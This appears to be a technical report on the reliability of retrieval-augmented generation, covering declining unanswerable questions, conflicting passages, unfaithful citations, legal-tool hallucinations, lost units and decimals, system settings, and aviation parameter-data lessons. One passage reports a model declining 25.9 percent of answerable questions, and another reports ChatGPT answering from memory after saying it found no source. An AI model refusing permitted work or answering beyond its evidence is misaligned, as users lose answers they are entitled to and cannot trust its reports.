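These models date from 2024, but newer ones have the same problem. For *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) built a document collection from a wiki about the video game Minecraft as it stood on 31 March 2025. They asked 300 questions about features that the wiki documented only later. The search finds closely related pages, but none that contain the answer.

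One question is how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is 4, but the collection covers only leather, iron, gold and diamond armour. Gemma 4 31B correctly replied that the context didn't contain the answer. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armour was not a recognised item, gave its value as 0 and offered the value for golden armour instead. Thakur and colleagues count this as a failure, because an item missing from old documents may still exist. A model using a six-month-old drug reference could make the same mistake when asked about a new medicine.

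Thakur and colleagues tested 27 models in 40 configurations, running some models both with and without extended reasoning. In 38 of the 40, retrieving once made the model significantly more likely to report that it lacked the answer. Allowing up to two further rounds of retrieval significantly reduced this benefit in 30 of the 40, while accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5 to 69.3 percent. Neither larger nor more recent models were significantly better at reporting that they lacked the answer.

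Joren and colleagues counted how often models declined any question, including the many that the documents had made answerable, while Thakur and colleagues counted only questions that the models should have declined. This difference may explain why retrieval seems to have the opposite effect in Joren and colleagues' tests, where Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without documents but only 18.6 percent with them.

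Passages with no connection to the question cause much less trouble. *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026) tested three recent models with five irrelevant documents per question. Two of the models detected more than 99 percent of the time that the answer was missing, and GPT-5-nano did so 94 percent of the time. A test that uses only irrelevant documents will therefore make a system look safer than it is.

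Many real questions are only partly answerable. For example, a user might ask for a part's weight and temperature limit when the manual gives only the weight. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) points out that most tests give each answer a single score, although the right response here is to answer one half of the question and decline the other.

### When the passages contradict the model's memory

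When a passage from a well-maintained collection conflicts with what the model learned in training, the model should normally follow the passage. Operators load documents largely to override what the model learned, such as a dosing rule that has since changed. But the passage can be wrong. If text extraction lost the decimal point in a dose, the model's memory may be the only part of the system that could reveal the mistake. The safest answer would report the document's value and warn that it differs from the usual one. The model can give this warning only for well-known facts, because it remembers little about a company's internal procedures.

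Experiments suggest that models usually follow the passages they are given, even when they shouldn't. When Lewis and colleagues swapped the Wikipedia index in 2020, most of the answers changed with it. In tests by Ahmed and colleagues, outdated documents led models to replace some correct answers from memory with wrong ones. The Qwen models in *MuninAI* treated a fact's absence from five documents as evidence that it was unavailable.

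A model may rely more on what it learned in training when a passage describes an exception to a familiar rule. In *Hallucination-Free?*, a study of commercial legal research tools, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) warn that a model may have seen far more training text about a general legal rule than about its exception, so it might follow the general rule even if the search found the exception. They offer this as a reason to expect errors and did not measure it separately.

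Better instructions may not help much with misleading passages. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* describes tests by Setiawan (2026) in which small models were explicitly told to decline if the evidence was inadequate. The instruction worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. This makes sense, since a wrong dose in a document, for example, looks just like a right one. Larger models might notice implausible values more often, but an operator would have to test this with their own documents.

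### When the passages contradict each other

Suppose the pump assistant's search returns the torque passages from both revisions of the manual, because nobody filtered out the one that doesn't apply. The prompt now contains 45 N·m and 38 N·m, and the model can choose a value, report the conflict or decline. The right response depends on what else is in the prompt:

- If the technician has said that the pump has the new bolt, and revision D's passage says that its value is for that bolt, the model should answer 38 N·m.
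- If the passages explain which bolt each value is for, but the technician hasn't said which one the pump has, the model should give both values with their conditions and ask.
- If nothing in the prompt explains the difference, the model should show the two values and decline to recommend either.

Choosing the later revision by default would be unsafe because the older pumps still need 45 N·m. Under Joren and colleagues' definition, the context is sufficient in the first two situations but not in the third.

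Many models don't handle such conflicts this carefully. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 identified the inconsistency in every task with contradictory evidence and declined to answer, but many other models relied on one source without comparing it with the rest. Claude Sonnet 4 also declined 25.9 percent of the questions it should have answered, the highest rate of any tested model, compared with 6.5 percent for GPT-5. Its perfect score on contradictions may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to decline. The Evidence Sufficiency Benchmark by Zhang and Wu (2026), as summarised in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, also found that models answer too readily when the evidence conflicts.

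In legal research, choosing between sources can be hard even when the information needed is available, because courts overrule earlier decisions and higher courts bind lower ones. Magesh and colleagues found that Lexis+ AI, a research tool from LexisNexis, presented the rule from *Arturo D.* as current law and cited in support *People v. Lopez*, the case that had overturned it. Westlaw's tool stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do.

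### Correct answers, grounded answers and faithful citations

An answer can be correct or fully supported by the passages without being both. When it cites a passage, a third property is whether the cited text actually contributed to the answer.

| Property | How to check it | How it can fail when the others look fine |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is correct | Compare it with the facts | The answer accurately repeats an outdated document |
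| The answer is grounded | Compare it with the retrieved passages | The model gives the right answer from memory, and no passage supports it |
| The citation is faithful | Change the cited passage and see whether the answer or the citation changes | The model answers from memory and then cites a passage that happens to agree |

Magesh and colleagues use "grounded" in a stricter sense, calling an answer grounded only if its key statements cite legal sources that support them and apply. An answer that accurately summarises a case from the wrong jurisdiction would be grounded in the usual sense but "misgrounded" in theirs. Groundedness scores from different studies are therefore not always comparable.

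Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, define a citation as faithful if the cited document was retrieved, supports the statement, and causally influenced it. Suppose a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so. If the model produced "Berlin" from memory and looked for a matching document afterwards, the citation is correct but not faithful. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. A reader can't detect it from the answer, because a faithful citation would look the same.

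Wallat and colleagues tested whether Command R+, which Cohere trained specifically for RAG, cites the passages it used. The model first answered questions from five passages and cited them. The researchers then copied a few words from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different passage and ran the model again. A model that cites what it used shouldn't cite a passage just because those words were added to it. When the new answer repeated the original statement, the model cited the altered passage 12 percent of the time if it came from a random document, and 57 percent of the time if it was relevant but the model hadn't cited it before.

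Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control in which they planted nothing. In one example, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the television episode instead. This happened for 9.1 to 14.8 percent of cited statements on three sets of Wikipedia questions and 2.9 percent on a set based on web pages.

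One version of the test altered a passage that the model already cited for another sentence. The new answer cited this passage 79 to 90 percent of the time, but in the control, with no planted words, it did so 100 percent of the time. The high rate is therefore not evidence that the planted words caused the citation.

The gap between 57 percent and roughly 14 percent has several possible causes. Wallat and colleagues excluded the 30 to 37 percent of answers that no longer contained the original statement. Counting all of those as citations that didn't move would reduce the 57 percent to between 36 and 40 percent. The models and prompts also differed. Neither study measured how often citations are unfaithful in ordinary use. Both planted text, and in cases like the Ledger example, the altered passage arguably now gives some support for the answer. The studies do show that a few matching words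 can be enough to attract a citation.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct final answers. The agents' citations moved about as often as the original model's, and one agent did slightly worse. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points or more.

An unfaithful citation can still be useful if the cited passage supports the answer, because the reader can check it. It is less useful for maintaining the collection, because correcting the cited document may not change an answer that came from the model's memory. Asking the same question before and after the correction is a more direct way to check its effect than reading the citation.

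### What happened in legal and medical use

Lawyers were among the first professionals to use RAG products widely, and vendors made strong claims about the products. LexisNexis, for example, advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations. In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested such claims with 202 questions, which they had registered publicly in advance so that they wouldn't pick questions to suit the results. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it.

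| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete or declined | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | about 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | about 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | over 17% |

All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without documents, so retrieval appeared to help, although the tools also differed from GPT-4 in other ways. Westlaw's rate was high partly because its answers were longer, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a longer answer has more chances to contain an error. People scored the answers by hand, and a separate reviewer agreed with the original labels 85.4 percent of the time.

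The vendors have since replaced or updated these products, so the figures describe them as they were in early 2024. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested newer tools in July 2025 with 200 questions about US law. When they gave a response, three specialised products were 78 to 81 percent accurate and ChatGPT was 80 percent accurate. All four scored higher overall than a group of lawyers working without generative AI. In some cases ChatGPT disclosed that it couldn't find a particular judgment or law, then answered from memory anyway.

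Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders did not take part, so the results don't show whether the products in the 2024 study have improved. Vendors could also withdraw before publication, so the published scores may overstate how well the market as a whole performs.

In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight research systems on European data protection law and a national civil code. Between 8 and 48 percent of the answers contained at least one claim that the evidence contradicted or didn't support. The best combination, GPT-5 with BM25 search, had such a claim in 8.3 percent of its answers on the civil code and 20.1 percent of its answers on data protection. On data protection, only 1.5 percent of its individual claims were contradicted or unsupported, but its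 answers contained about 18 claims each.

When Das and colleagues replaced BM25 with an embedding search, GPT-5's rate on data protection rose from 20.1 to 36.2 percent, so the retriever can matter as much as the model. For the best system on the civil code, their stricter count, which includes only contradicted claims, is 16.6 percent, while the broader count is 8.3 percent. The stricter count should never be higher than the broader one, so the two may be based on different reference texts.

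*Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) reports that experienced defenders put 100 questions to NotebookLM, a RAG application, and found problems in 66 percent of the answers. The problems included wrong references to the source documents and a failure to deal with legal nuance, so the figure isn't a hallucination rate.

Some errors have reached the courts. In April 2026, a US federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, a newer Westlaw product, according to beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026). *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. Neither source gives the number of error-free filings prepared with AI, so the growth in cases may reflect wider use more than worse tools.

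The evidence from medicine is less clear. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) had experts assess each stage of a conventional medical RAG system to find where it failed, then tested a version designed to fix the weaknesses. Clinicians compared the two systems' results on 40 dermatology cases without being told which system had produced which, and rated the improved system's top three diagnoses as somewhat more appropriate. The comparison covered only 40 cases from one specialty, so the difference could be due to chance, and it is weak evidence about whether RAG makes other medical advice safer.

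## Parameter values in documents and the settings of the system

In maintenance or drug dosing, the most important part of an answer is often a single number. A number that loses its decimal point becomes a different number and may not look wrong, whereas a misspelt word is usually still readable. An error can enter between the document and the answer, or when someone changes one of the system's settings.

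### How a number changes between the document and the answer

A number is only useful with its unit. Revision D of the pump manual gives 38 N·m, but some torque wrenches are marked in pound-feet, and one pound-foot is about 1.356 N·m. If the answer omits the unit and the technician sets the wrench to 38 pound-feet, the bolt receives

38 × 1.356 ≈ 51.5 N·m

This is 36 percent too much, about twice the error from using revision C's 45 N·m. Someone who checked only the digits in the answer against the manual would find nothing wrong. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Data Safety Guidance* (2026), from a professional network of safety engineers, lists consistency as a separate data property and gives units as its example.

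Units often go missing because a table states them once, in a heading. Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika (2026), in *Beyond Top-K*, measured this in a 780-page financial report from the Indian state of Gujarat. Some of its tables give amounts in lakh (100,000 rupees) and others in crore (10 million rupees), so the wrong unit changes an amount by a factor of 100. The median distance from a row of numbers up to the heading with its unit was 13 lines, and the longest was 143. Tamang and colleagues split the report into passages of different lengths and counted those that contained numbers from a table but no unit, or no financial year:

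| Passage length | No unit, plain splitting | No unit, headings copied | No year, plain splitting | No year, headings copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 characters | 67.4% | 14.7% | 73.8% | 30.1% |
| 2,000 characters | 18.0% | 0.3% | 45.9% | 28.9% |
| 4,000 characters | 5.4% | 0.4% | 40.5% | 27.2% |

In the columns marked "headings copied", the software looked back up to 200 lines for the nearest unit and year and copied them into the passage. With 2,000-character passages, this supplied almost all the missing units. More than a quarter of the passages still had no year, because the report gives the year once for a table that runs over many pages. A torque table that names the bolt only on its first page would have the same problem.

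Text extraction can also change numbers. The Gujarat report prints two interest rates as 11.00 and 10.00 percent, but the extraction software put the digits in one table cell and the decimal point in the cell below, so the text read 1100 and 1000. Errors of this size affected 11 rows, or 0.09 percent of those with numbers. The detached decimal points were almost all in two of the report's statements. A reviewer who checked 100 random rows would have had about a 9 percent chance of finding one of the 11. Checking a few rows from every table would be a better use of that time.

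Other extraction programs damaged the tables more. One packed up to 30 printed rows into a single cell, and another separated the row labels from their figures, which no later step can undo. Merged cells are a problem even when the extraction works. A merged cell applies to several rows, but its content may appear only once in the extracted text, so the other rows look blank. In *LIT-RAGBench*, most models could read ordinary rows and columns but had difficulty with merged cells, especially the small and medium-sized open models.

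Proofreading is a weak defence against reading a value from the wrong column, since a person who misreads a table once may misread it the same way again. Tamang and colleagues instead checked that the values in the table added up, for example that revenue plus capital equalled the total. A torque table that lists both newton-metres and pound-feet would allow a similar check. A row that lists 38 N·m should also list 28 pound-feet, and a script can confirm that the ratio of the two values is close to 1.356 in every row. Swapped columns or a lost decimal point would usually change that ratio.

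A missing condition can do as much damage as a missing unit. Suppose a guideline gives a dose of 30 mg per kilogram per day, divided into three doses. A child who weighs 20 kg should receive 600 mg a day, or 200 mg each time. If the system shortens this to "30 mg per kilogram, three times a day", the child would receive 1,800 mg a day, even though every number in the answer appears in the guideline.

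Models may also reduce a range to one figure. If the manual allowed 36 to 40 N·m and the model answered 38, a wrench that is inaccurate by up to 5 percent would still apply between 36.1 and 39.9 N·m, which is within the range. If the model answered 40, the same wrench could apply 42 N·m, and the technician couldn't allow for this without knowing that 40 was the upper limit.

### Tests of answers that contain numbers

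Tamang and colleagues asked 51 questions about the Gujarat report and compared several ways of supplying the text to Gemini 2.5 Pro. With embedding search, the model answered 15.7 percent correctly, even though the passages included copied headings. It answered 51.0 percent correctly with BM25 and 58.8 percent as an agent that could search for words and then read any range of lines. The agent could keep reading upwards until it reached the heading with the unit.

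The gap between embedding search and the other two methods was widest on the 24 questions that asked for one printed figure. Embedding search led to correct answers on 12.5 percent of these, BM25 on 62.5 percent and the agent on 70.8 percent. Thousands of rows in the report look alike, so their embeddings are probably similar too. The test was too small to show whether the agent was more accurate than BM25, and the agent cost almost three times as much per question. The test also used only one document, and Tamang and colleagues, who built the agent, added questions in areas where they knew passage search was weak.

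They also checked automatically whether every figure in an answer appeared in the text the system had retrieved or read. 47.9 percent of the answers passed with embedding search and 67.3 percent with BM25. This check is easy to run and finds invented numbers, but the child's dose of "30 mg per kilogram, three times a day" would pass it.

Models make numerical mistakes even when they have the right text. *T²-RAGBench* (2025) gave models the correct context for questions that combine text and tables, then examined 1,583 of the wrong answers by hand. Most came from faulty arithmetic, parsing errors or unnecessary reasoning. About 6 percent occurred because the questions had been reworded for the test, and in nearly nine out of ten of these, the new wording asked for a percentage instead of a value. Some RAG systems also reword the user's question before searching, and could introduce the same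 error.

*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) separates numerical errors from invented content. In its example, a model incorrectly added two amounts from the retrieved text. In *LIT-RAGBench*, models asked in Japanese often wrote 760 million yen where the answer was 7.6 billion. Some also answered "500 MB" to a question that asked for gigabytes, which the benchmark marked as wrong even though 500 MB equals 0.5 GB. Instructing the model to answer in the requested unit can prevent that mismatch, but the model may then convert the value incorrectly. When the benchmark split tables longer than 512 tokens into passages, nearly all the models failed to find the relevant data.

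The errors in these tests involve money, interest rates and amounts of data. The same mechanisms would affect doses and torque settings, but the error rates could be quite different, since a service manual has fewer near-identical numbers than a state's accounts.

### Settings that can change an answer

The pump assistant could give a different answer tomorrow with exactly the same manuals. At least nine settings can cause this:

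| Setting | What it determines | Possible effect on the pump answer |
|---|---|---|
| Passage length | Where the software cuts the manual | A short passage contains "38" but not the heading with the unit |
| Overlap | How much text neighbouring passages share | Without overlap, a cut can separate the value from its condition |
| k | How many passages the model receives | A higher k may add the missing heading, or revision C's 45 N·m |
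| Similarity threshold | The lowest score a passage may have | With the earlier scores of 0.96 and 0.872, a threshold of 0.9 keeps revision C and drops revision D |
| Embedding model | The scores and the order of the passages | The old threshold may now exclude different passages |
| Instruction text | What the model should do with the passages | "Answer in one short sentence" may remove the warning |
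| Model version | The weights that produce the answer | A new version may convert units without being asked |
| Sampling temperature | How often the model picks a less probable token | The answer may differ from one run to the next |
| Output limit | The maximum length of the answer | The text may stop before the condition |

Temperature has an exact definition. A language model gives each possible next token a probability p, and the temperature T changes these probabilities before the software picks one:

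p_i(T) = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

Suppose the model has only two candidates for the torque, "38" with a probability of 0.8 and "45" with 0.2. At T = 1, the probabilities stay as they are. At T = 0.5, the probability of "45" falls to 0.04 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 6 percent, and at T = 2 it rises to about 33 percent. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, which makes answers more repeatable but not more accurate. If the passages had led the model to give "45" the higher probability, a temperature of zero would produce the wrong torque every time.

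Tamang and colleagues varied passage length and k for embedding search, with the same 51 questions and the same model. The share of correct answers was:

| Passage length | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 characters | 17.6% | 17.6% | 35.3% |
| 4,000 characters | 19.6% | 21.6% | 29.4% |

Raising k from 8 to 16 doubled the score for the shorter passages and increased the cost per question by 41 percent. Tamang and colleagues suggest that retrieving more passages makes it more likely that one of them contains the heading for the number. The total amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because the model answered 18 questions correctly with sixteen passages of 2,000 characters but only 11 with eight passages of 4,000, which contain about as much text.

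The two settings may also interact. Longer passages did slightly better at k = 4 and k = 8 and worse at k = 16. These differences are between one and three questions, so they could be chance. If the interaction is real, an engineer who tuned passage length at k = 8 and then raised k might end up with the wrong length. Testing one setting at a time can't reveal an interaction between them.

Other settings can matter as much. Das and colleagues found this when they changed the retriever, and Walker and colleagues found it when they reserved places in the prompt for safety text. None of these experiments isolates the effect of overlap, the similarity threshold, the wording of the instruction or the temperature, so an operator would have to measure those effects with its own documents and questions.

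Tamang and colleagues almost missed a failure caused by the output limit. Gemini's hidden reasoning counts towards this limit, and in 2 of 175 early runs the model used its whole allowance on reasoning and returned an empty answer. The scoring software recorded these as wrong answers, so a badly chosen setting looked like a weakness of the model.

### How much answers vary when nothing changes

Tamang and colleagues ran one configuration twice, with passages of 2,000 characters and k = 8. It answered 8 of 51 questions correctly the first time (15.7 percent) and 9 the second (17.6 percent). They attribute the difference to the language model, which can respond differently to the same input. A gain of two percentage points in this test is therefore weak evidence that a new setting helps, but the jump from 9 to 18 correct answers at k = 16 is much harder to explain by chance.

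Comparing two total scores can miss changes in the individual answers. If three wrong answers become right and two right ones become wrong, the total rises by only one, although five answers changed. For the pump assistant, it would be more useful to ask the same torque question many times and count how often the number, the unit or the condition changes. This takes many runs, because an assistant that gives the wrong torque one time in ten has a 35 percent chance of passing ten runs without an error, and still a 4 percent chance of passing thirty.

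Setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness, but some variation can remain. Computers round results as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again, but adding the two 4s first gives 1000 + 8, which rounds to 1010. A server that processes many users' questions together may add numbers in a different order depending on how busy it is. If two tokens are almost equally probable, rounding can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may differ.

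A vendor can also change a hosted model without changing its name. Tamang and colleagues ran their embedding model on their own computer so that such an update couldn't alter their results. An operator using a hosted model can record its exact version, if the vendor offers one, and regularly repeat a fixed set of questions to detect changes.

### Data that changes a program's behaviour in aviation and rail

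Safety engineers had to deal with data of this kind long before RAG. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, calls it a parameter data item. According to *PDI's*, a page from the aviation consultancy AFuzion, the standard defines this as a set of data that influences the software's behaviour without modifying its executable code, and that the developer manages as a separate item. The previous version, DO-178B, had no provision for such data, but DO-278A, the counterpart of DO-178C for air traffic systems, also has one. For example, several air traffic control centres might run the same program with different maps of their airspace.

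The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1000 Parameter Data Items Clarifications* (2020) explains the idea with examples from industry. The forum is a user group of the two bodies that publish DO-178C, and its papers are informational, not official guidance. In one example, an engine's control computer uses a pressure sensor to calculate the fuel flow, and an error in the sensor can make the engine flame out. Each sensor needs its own correction table, which the manufacturer measures and loads during production. Nobody could create thousands of tables in advance for the certification, so the developer specifies the table's size and the range of its values, and tests the software against those limits. The manufacturer then checks each table during the product's acceptance test.

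In the forum's example of flight control data, the software's range check rejects values outside the valid range, but an error within it could still affect safety. One aircraft manufacturer therefore writes a separate specification for each data file. Its staff compare the specification by hand with the configuration the customer ordered and with rules about ranges and incompatible combinations. They also test the file in the aircraft.

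The forum advises that if a tool fills in the data and nobody verifies the result, the developer should qualify the tool, which means showing under the standard's rules that it is dependable enough. This advice applies quite directly to document collections. If a program extracts torque tables from PDFs, either someone should check the extracted values or the operator needs evidence that the program doesn't produce errors like the 1100 percent interest rate.

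Rail engineers use the term "application data" for data specific to one installation. CENELEC's *Cross-functional Software Standard for Railways* (2022), a draft of the current European standard, defines generic software as software that can serve a variety of installations when supplied with such data. The draft has separate chapters for developing the software and for developing the data. The same signalling program could control two stations with different track layouts, but engineers would still have to check each station's data, however well they had tested the program.

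### The A400M crash

On 9 May 2015, an Airbus A400M military transport aircraft crashed near Seville minutes into a test flight, killing four of the six crew. Three of its four engines had lost their torque calibration parameters. These values let an engine's computer interpret the measurements it receives. They differ for each engine, according to The Irish Times' *Spain plane crash may have been due to missing data*, published weeks after the accident.

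*Airbus knew of software vulnerability before A400M crash* (Hepher, 2017) describes the findings of the Spanish military's confidential accident report, drawing on extracts and three people familiar with the inquiry. Airbus workers were installing engine software on the ground when the installation failed and erased the data for three engines. The next upload didn't restore the files. Seven months before the crash, the engine makers had warned Airbus and the European regulator that installation errors could erase engine data and that technicians might not be alerted before take-off. The investigators judged the response to this warning inadequate.

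The crew had no way to see the problem in time, because the cockpit was designed to give its first warning at a height of 120 metres. Regulators had accepted this because a failure seemed unlikely and the installation procedure included extra checks. After take-off the three engines froze at high power. Air traffic controllers told the crew to stay at 1,500 feet, so the pilots reduced power, and the engines then stuck at idle. Airbus' *Statement regarding Accident Information Transmission (AIT) to A400M operators* confirms this sequence from the flight recorders and adds that the fourth engine responded normally. The aircraft hit power lines as the crew tried to return to the airport.

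The previous edition of the Safety-Critical Systems Club's guidance (2025) classifies the accident as a loss of completeness. It still describes the erased data as unconfirmed, but it links to two news reports from June 2015, two years before the investigators finished their report. Hepher's account is better evidence on this point, though it is second-hand.

The engine computers were designed to limit the damage from a fault in one engine, but the same installation problem disabled three. A failed update to a document collection could similarly affect every user at once. If the pump company's nightly reload stopped halfway and left out revision D, the retriever would return the next most similar passages. The assistant would keep answering, perhaps with 45 N·m, and the company might not notice for weeks. Counting the passages and searching for a few critical values after each reload would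 reveal the loss before a technician relied on the answer.

Wrong data can be harder to detect than missing data. The Safety-Critical Systems Club also describes a Turkish Airlines Airbus A330 that landed partly off the runway at Kathmandu in March 2015. Its navigation database contained inaccurate coordinates for a planned runway change that the authorities had since withdrawn. The coordinates were in the right format and close to the true position, so a check for missing or impossible values would probably have accepted them.

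### How far the comparison with a document collection holds

A document collection fits the main part of the DO-178C definition because it influences the system's behaviour and the operator can replace it without changing the program or the model's weights. It therefore needs its own version number, an owner and a check before use. A printed manual is advice to a person, who may notice a missing page. Once the manual is in a RAG system, it also determines what the software displays.

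The comparison works even better for most of the system's settings. An engineer can specify that k must be a whole number between 3 and 10 and have the software reject anything else. But a permitted value can still be wrong for a particular system. The Safety-Critical Systems Club describes an MQ-9 drone that crashed in 2012 after its control station was converted from use with another type of drone. The throttle settings were wrong for the MQ-9 and commanded reverse thrust unless the throttle was fully forward. A checklist should have caught the error but didn't. Copying a similarity threshold from one document collection to another is a similar mistake, because the same score can mean a close match in one and a poor match in the other.

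The comparison fails for the documents themselves mainly because free text has no fixed set of valid values. A correction table for a pressure sensor has a known number of entries, each with a permitted range, but a passage can contain any sentence, such as "Tighten to 38 N·m, or slightly less if the thread is oiled", and no program can list all the acceptable ones. A passage's effect on the result is also less certain. An engineer can find the line of code that reads a calibration value, but any passage in a collection might be retrieved for a question nobody expected, and the model might then ignore it or combine it with something learned in training.

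An operator can restore some of this control by copying the critical values from the text into a structured record. For the pump, the record would contain the number 38, the unit N·m, the condition "new bolt only" and the source, revision D. Software can then check that no field is empty and that the number is within a permitted range. If that range is 20 to 60 N·m, the check would reject 380 but accept 38, 45 and 51.5, so a person still has to compare the record with the manual.

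## How retrieved data differ from training data as a source of risk

Most of the differences in risk between retrieved data and training data arise because an operator can keep a structured record only of the retrieved data. For example, an operator can record the torque given in a pump manual because the manual sits outside the model. Nobody can make such a record of what a model learned in training, because the weights have no separate entry for each fact.

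### What changes when a document changes

Training is a procedure, A, that turns a set of texts T into weights θ:

θ = A(T)

When someone asks a question q, the model uses those weights to give each possible response r a probability:

p_θ(r | i, D_k(q, C), q)

The bar means "given". As before, i is the instruction, D_k is the retrieved passages and q is the question. D_k(q, C) is an ordered list that depends on the question and the collection C. Training texts influence the answer through θ, while retrieved documents influence it only through the prompt.

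Suppose an operator replaces C with an updated collection C′ and changes nothing else. The model then receives a different prompt only for the questions in this set:

Q = {q : D_k(q, C) ≠ D_k(q, C′)}

If an update doesn't change the passages retrieved for a question, the prompt and the weights stay the same, and so do the probabilities of the model's answers. An engineer can therefore estimate how many questions an update affects by running old questions through the retriever on the document snapshots from before and after the update. If the pump company has logged 10,000 questions and a corrected torque passage changes the search results for 40 of them, the correction doesn't affect the other 9,960.

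Some retrievers make it harder to predict which passages the model will receive. BM25 calculates its word weights from the whole collection, so adding thousands of documents can change the ranking of passages that nobody edited. Agentic RAG makes prediction even harder because the model writes the later searches itself.

Training has no counterpart to Q. The model uses the same weights for every question, so one changed text in T could in principle affect any answer. Training a second model without the text wouldn't be enough to measure its effect because, as Cesarano and Monperrus point out, two runs of the same training procedure produce different weights. An engineer would have to train many models with the text and many without it to separate its effect from chance.

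| | Wrong value in the training data | Wrong value in the document collection |
|---|---|---|
| When it takes effect | When the developer releases a model trained on it | At the next update of the index |
| Answers it can change | Potentially any | Those whose prompt includes the passage |
| How to correct it | Train the model again or further | Edit the document and update the index |
| Who can correct it | Usually the model's developer | Whoever maintains the collection |
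| How to find the affected answers | No reliable method for large models | Search the logs for the passage |

If a clerk enters a torque of 83 N·m instead of 38 in the manual one afternoon and the index reloads at midnight, a technician could receive the wrong value the next morning. The company could correct the passage within minutes of noticing the error. It could also search its logs for every answer produced with that passage in the prompt and call the technicians who received them. Some of those answers may have come from the model's memory instead, but in a safety recall it is better to call too many technicians than to miss some. By contrast, a wrong torque on a public website might take a year to reach a released model through its training data, and would then remain until the developer replaced the model.

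Separate storage also lets an operator give users different levels of access. DSK's *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025) is guidance on RAG and personal data from the joint body of Germany's federal and state data protection authorities. It explains that an operator can restrict parts of a collection to certain roles, but nobody can control which users get which information out of a model's weights. A hospital could use such restrictions to keep psychiatric records from its billing staff. If it fine-tuned the model on the records instead, any user might be able to extract them.

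### Updating documents without updating the model

Cesarano and Monperrus contrast training datasets, which shape the weights once and then stay fixed at the version used, with retrieval collections, which "can be updated independently of the model itself". Operators often refresh these collections on a schedule or add documents continuously. The ability to make these updates is the main attraction of RAG, but it also means the system can change while its model version stays the same.

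A test measures a particular combination of weights, settings and documents. If the pump company tests its assistant in January and reloads the manuals every night, that combination is no longer in use by February. The January result still holds for test questions outside Q, provided the model and settings are unchanged, but the engineer has to check which questions those are. New documents also introduce new subjects, so a manual for a pump bought in February will prompt questions that nobody thought to test in January.

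An operator may not notice that the evidence is out of date, because these systems rarely fail with an error message. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a RAG system whose answers get worse over two weeks in which staff rebuilt the index with a new embedding model, tightened an output filter and edited the instruction text. The monitoring screens show normal response times and error rates throughout, so the team may learn of the problem only from user complaints. The team can't tell which change was responsible unless the system recorded which version of each component produced each answer.

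Going back to the last tested combination can be just as hard. Conventional software has lockfiles, which list the exact version of every component so an engineer can rebuild the same program. Cesarano and Monperrus find no equivalent that covers a model, its prompts, its index and the embedding model together, and propose creating one.

Hosted models can also change without the operator's involvement. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 percent in three months, with no way to select the earlier version. One benchmark on prime numbers is weak evidence about the model's general ability, but it shows that an operator's system could have changed even if the operator kept the same settings.

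### Deleting a document and making a model unlearn

Deleting a document from a RAG system is possible but takes more than one step. Copies of revision C, or of text from it, could remain in several places:

- the folder from which the nightly update copies files, which would restore the manual the next day
- the index, which holds the passages and their embeddings
- caches, which store recent search results or answers so that the system can reuse them
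- logs of prompts and answers
- backups and earlier snapshots
- notes that an agent has written to its own memory

The DSK considers deletion from the collection feasible because each database entry has an address, so ordinary procedures for deleting records after a retention period work for both documents and embeddings. An engineer can confirm the deletion by searching for a sentence from a deleted document.

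Logs are harder to deal with because the operator has reasons to keep them. The pump company needs them to find everyone who received the wrong torque. *Article 26* of the EU's AI Act, as published on a European Commission page, requires organisations using high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *LLMs with Retrieval-Augmented Generation Technology* (2025), however, lists minimal logging among the ways to reduce privacy risks. Which consideration matters more depends on why the document had to be removed. Keeping revision C in the logs does no harm if it was merely wrong, and may help an investigation, but every remaining copy of a patient's file is a privacy risk. Recording the identifier and version of each retrieved passage, without its text, would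 partly meet both needs.

Retrieved text can also enter training through logs. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, operators record requests, search results and answers, and use these records for fine-tuning. If the pump company fine-tuned a model on last year's logs, the 45 N·m value from revision C could become part of the weights, and deleting the manual would not remove it.

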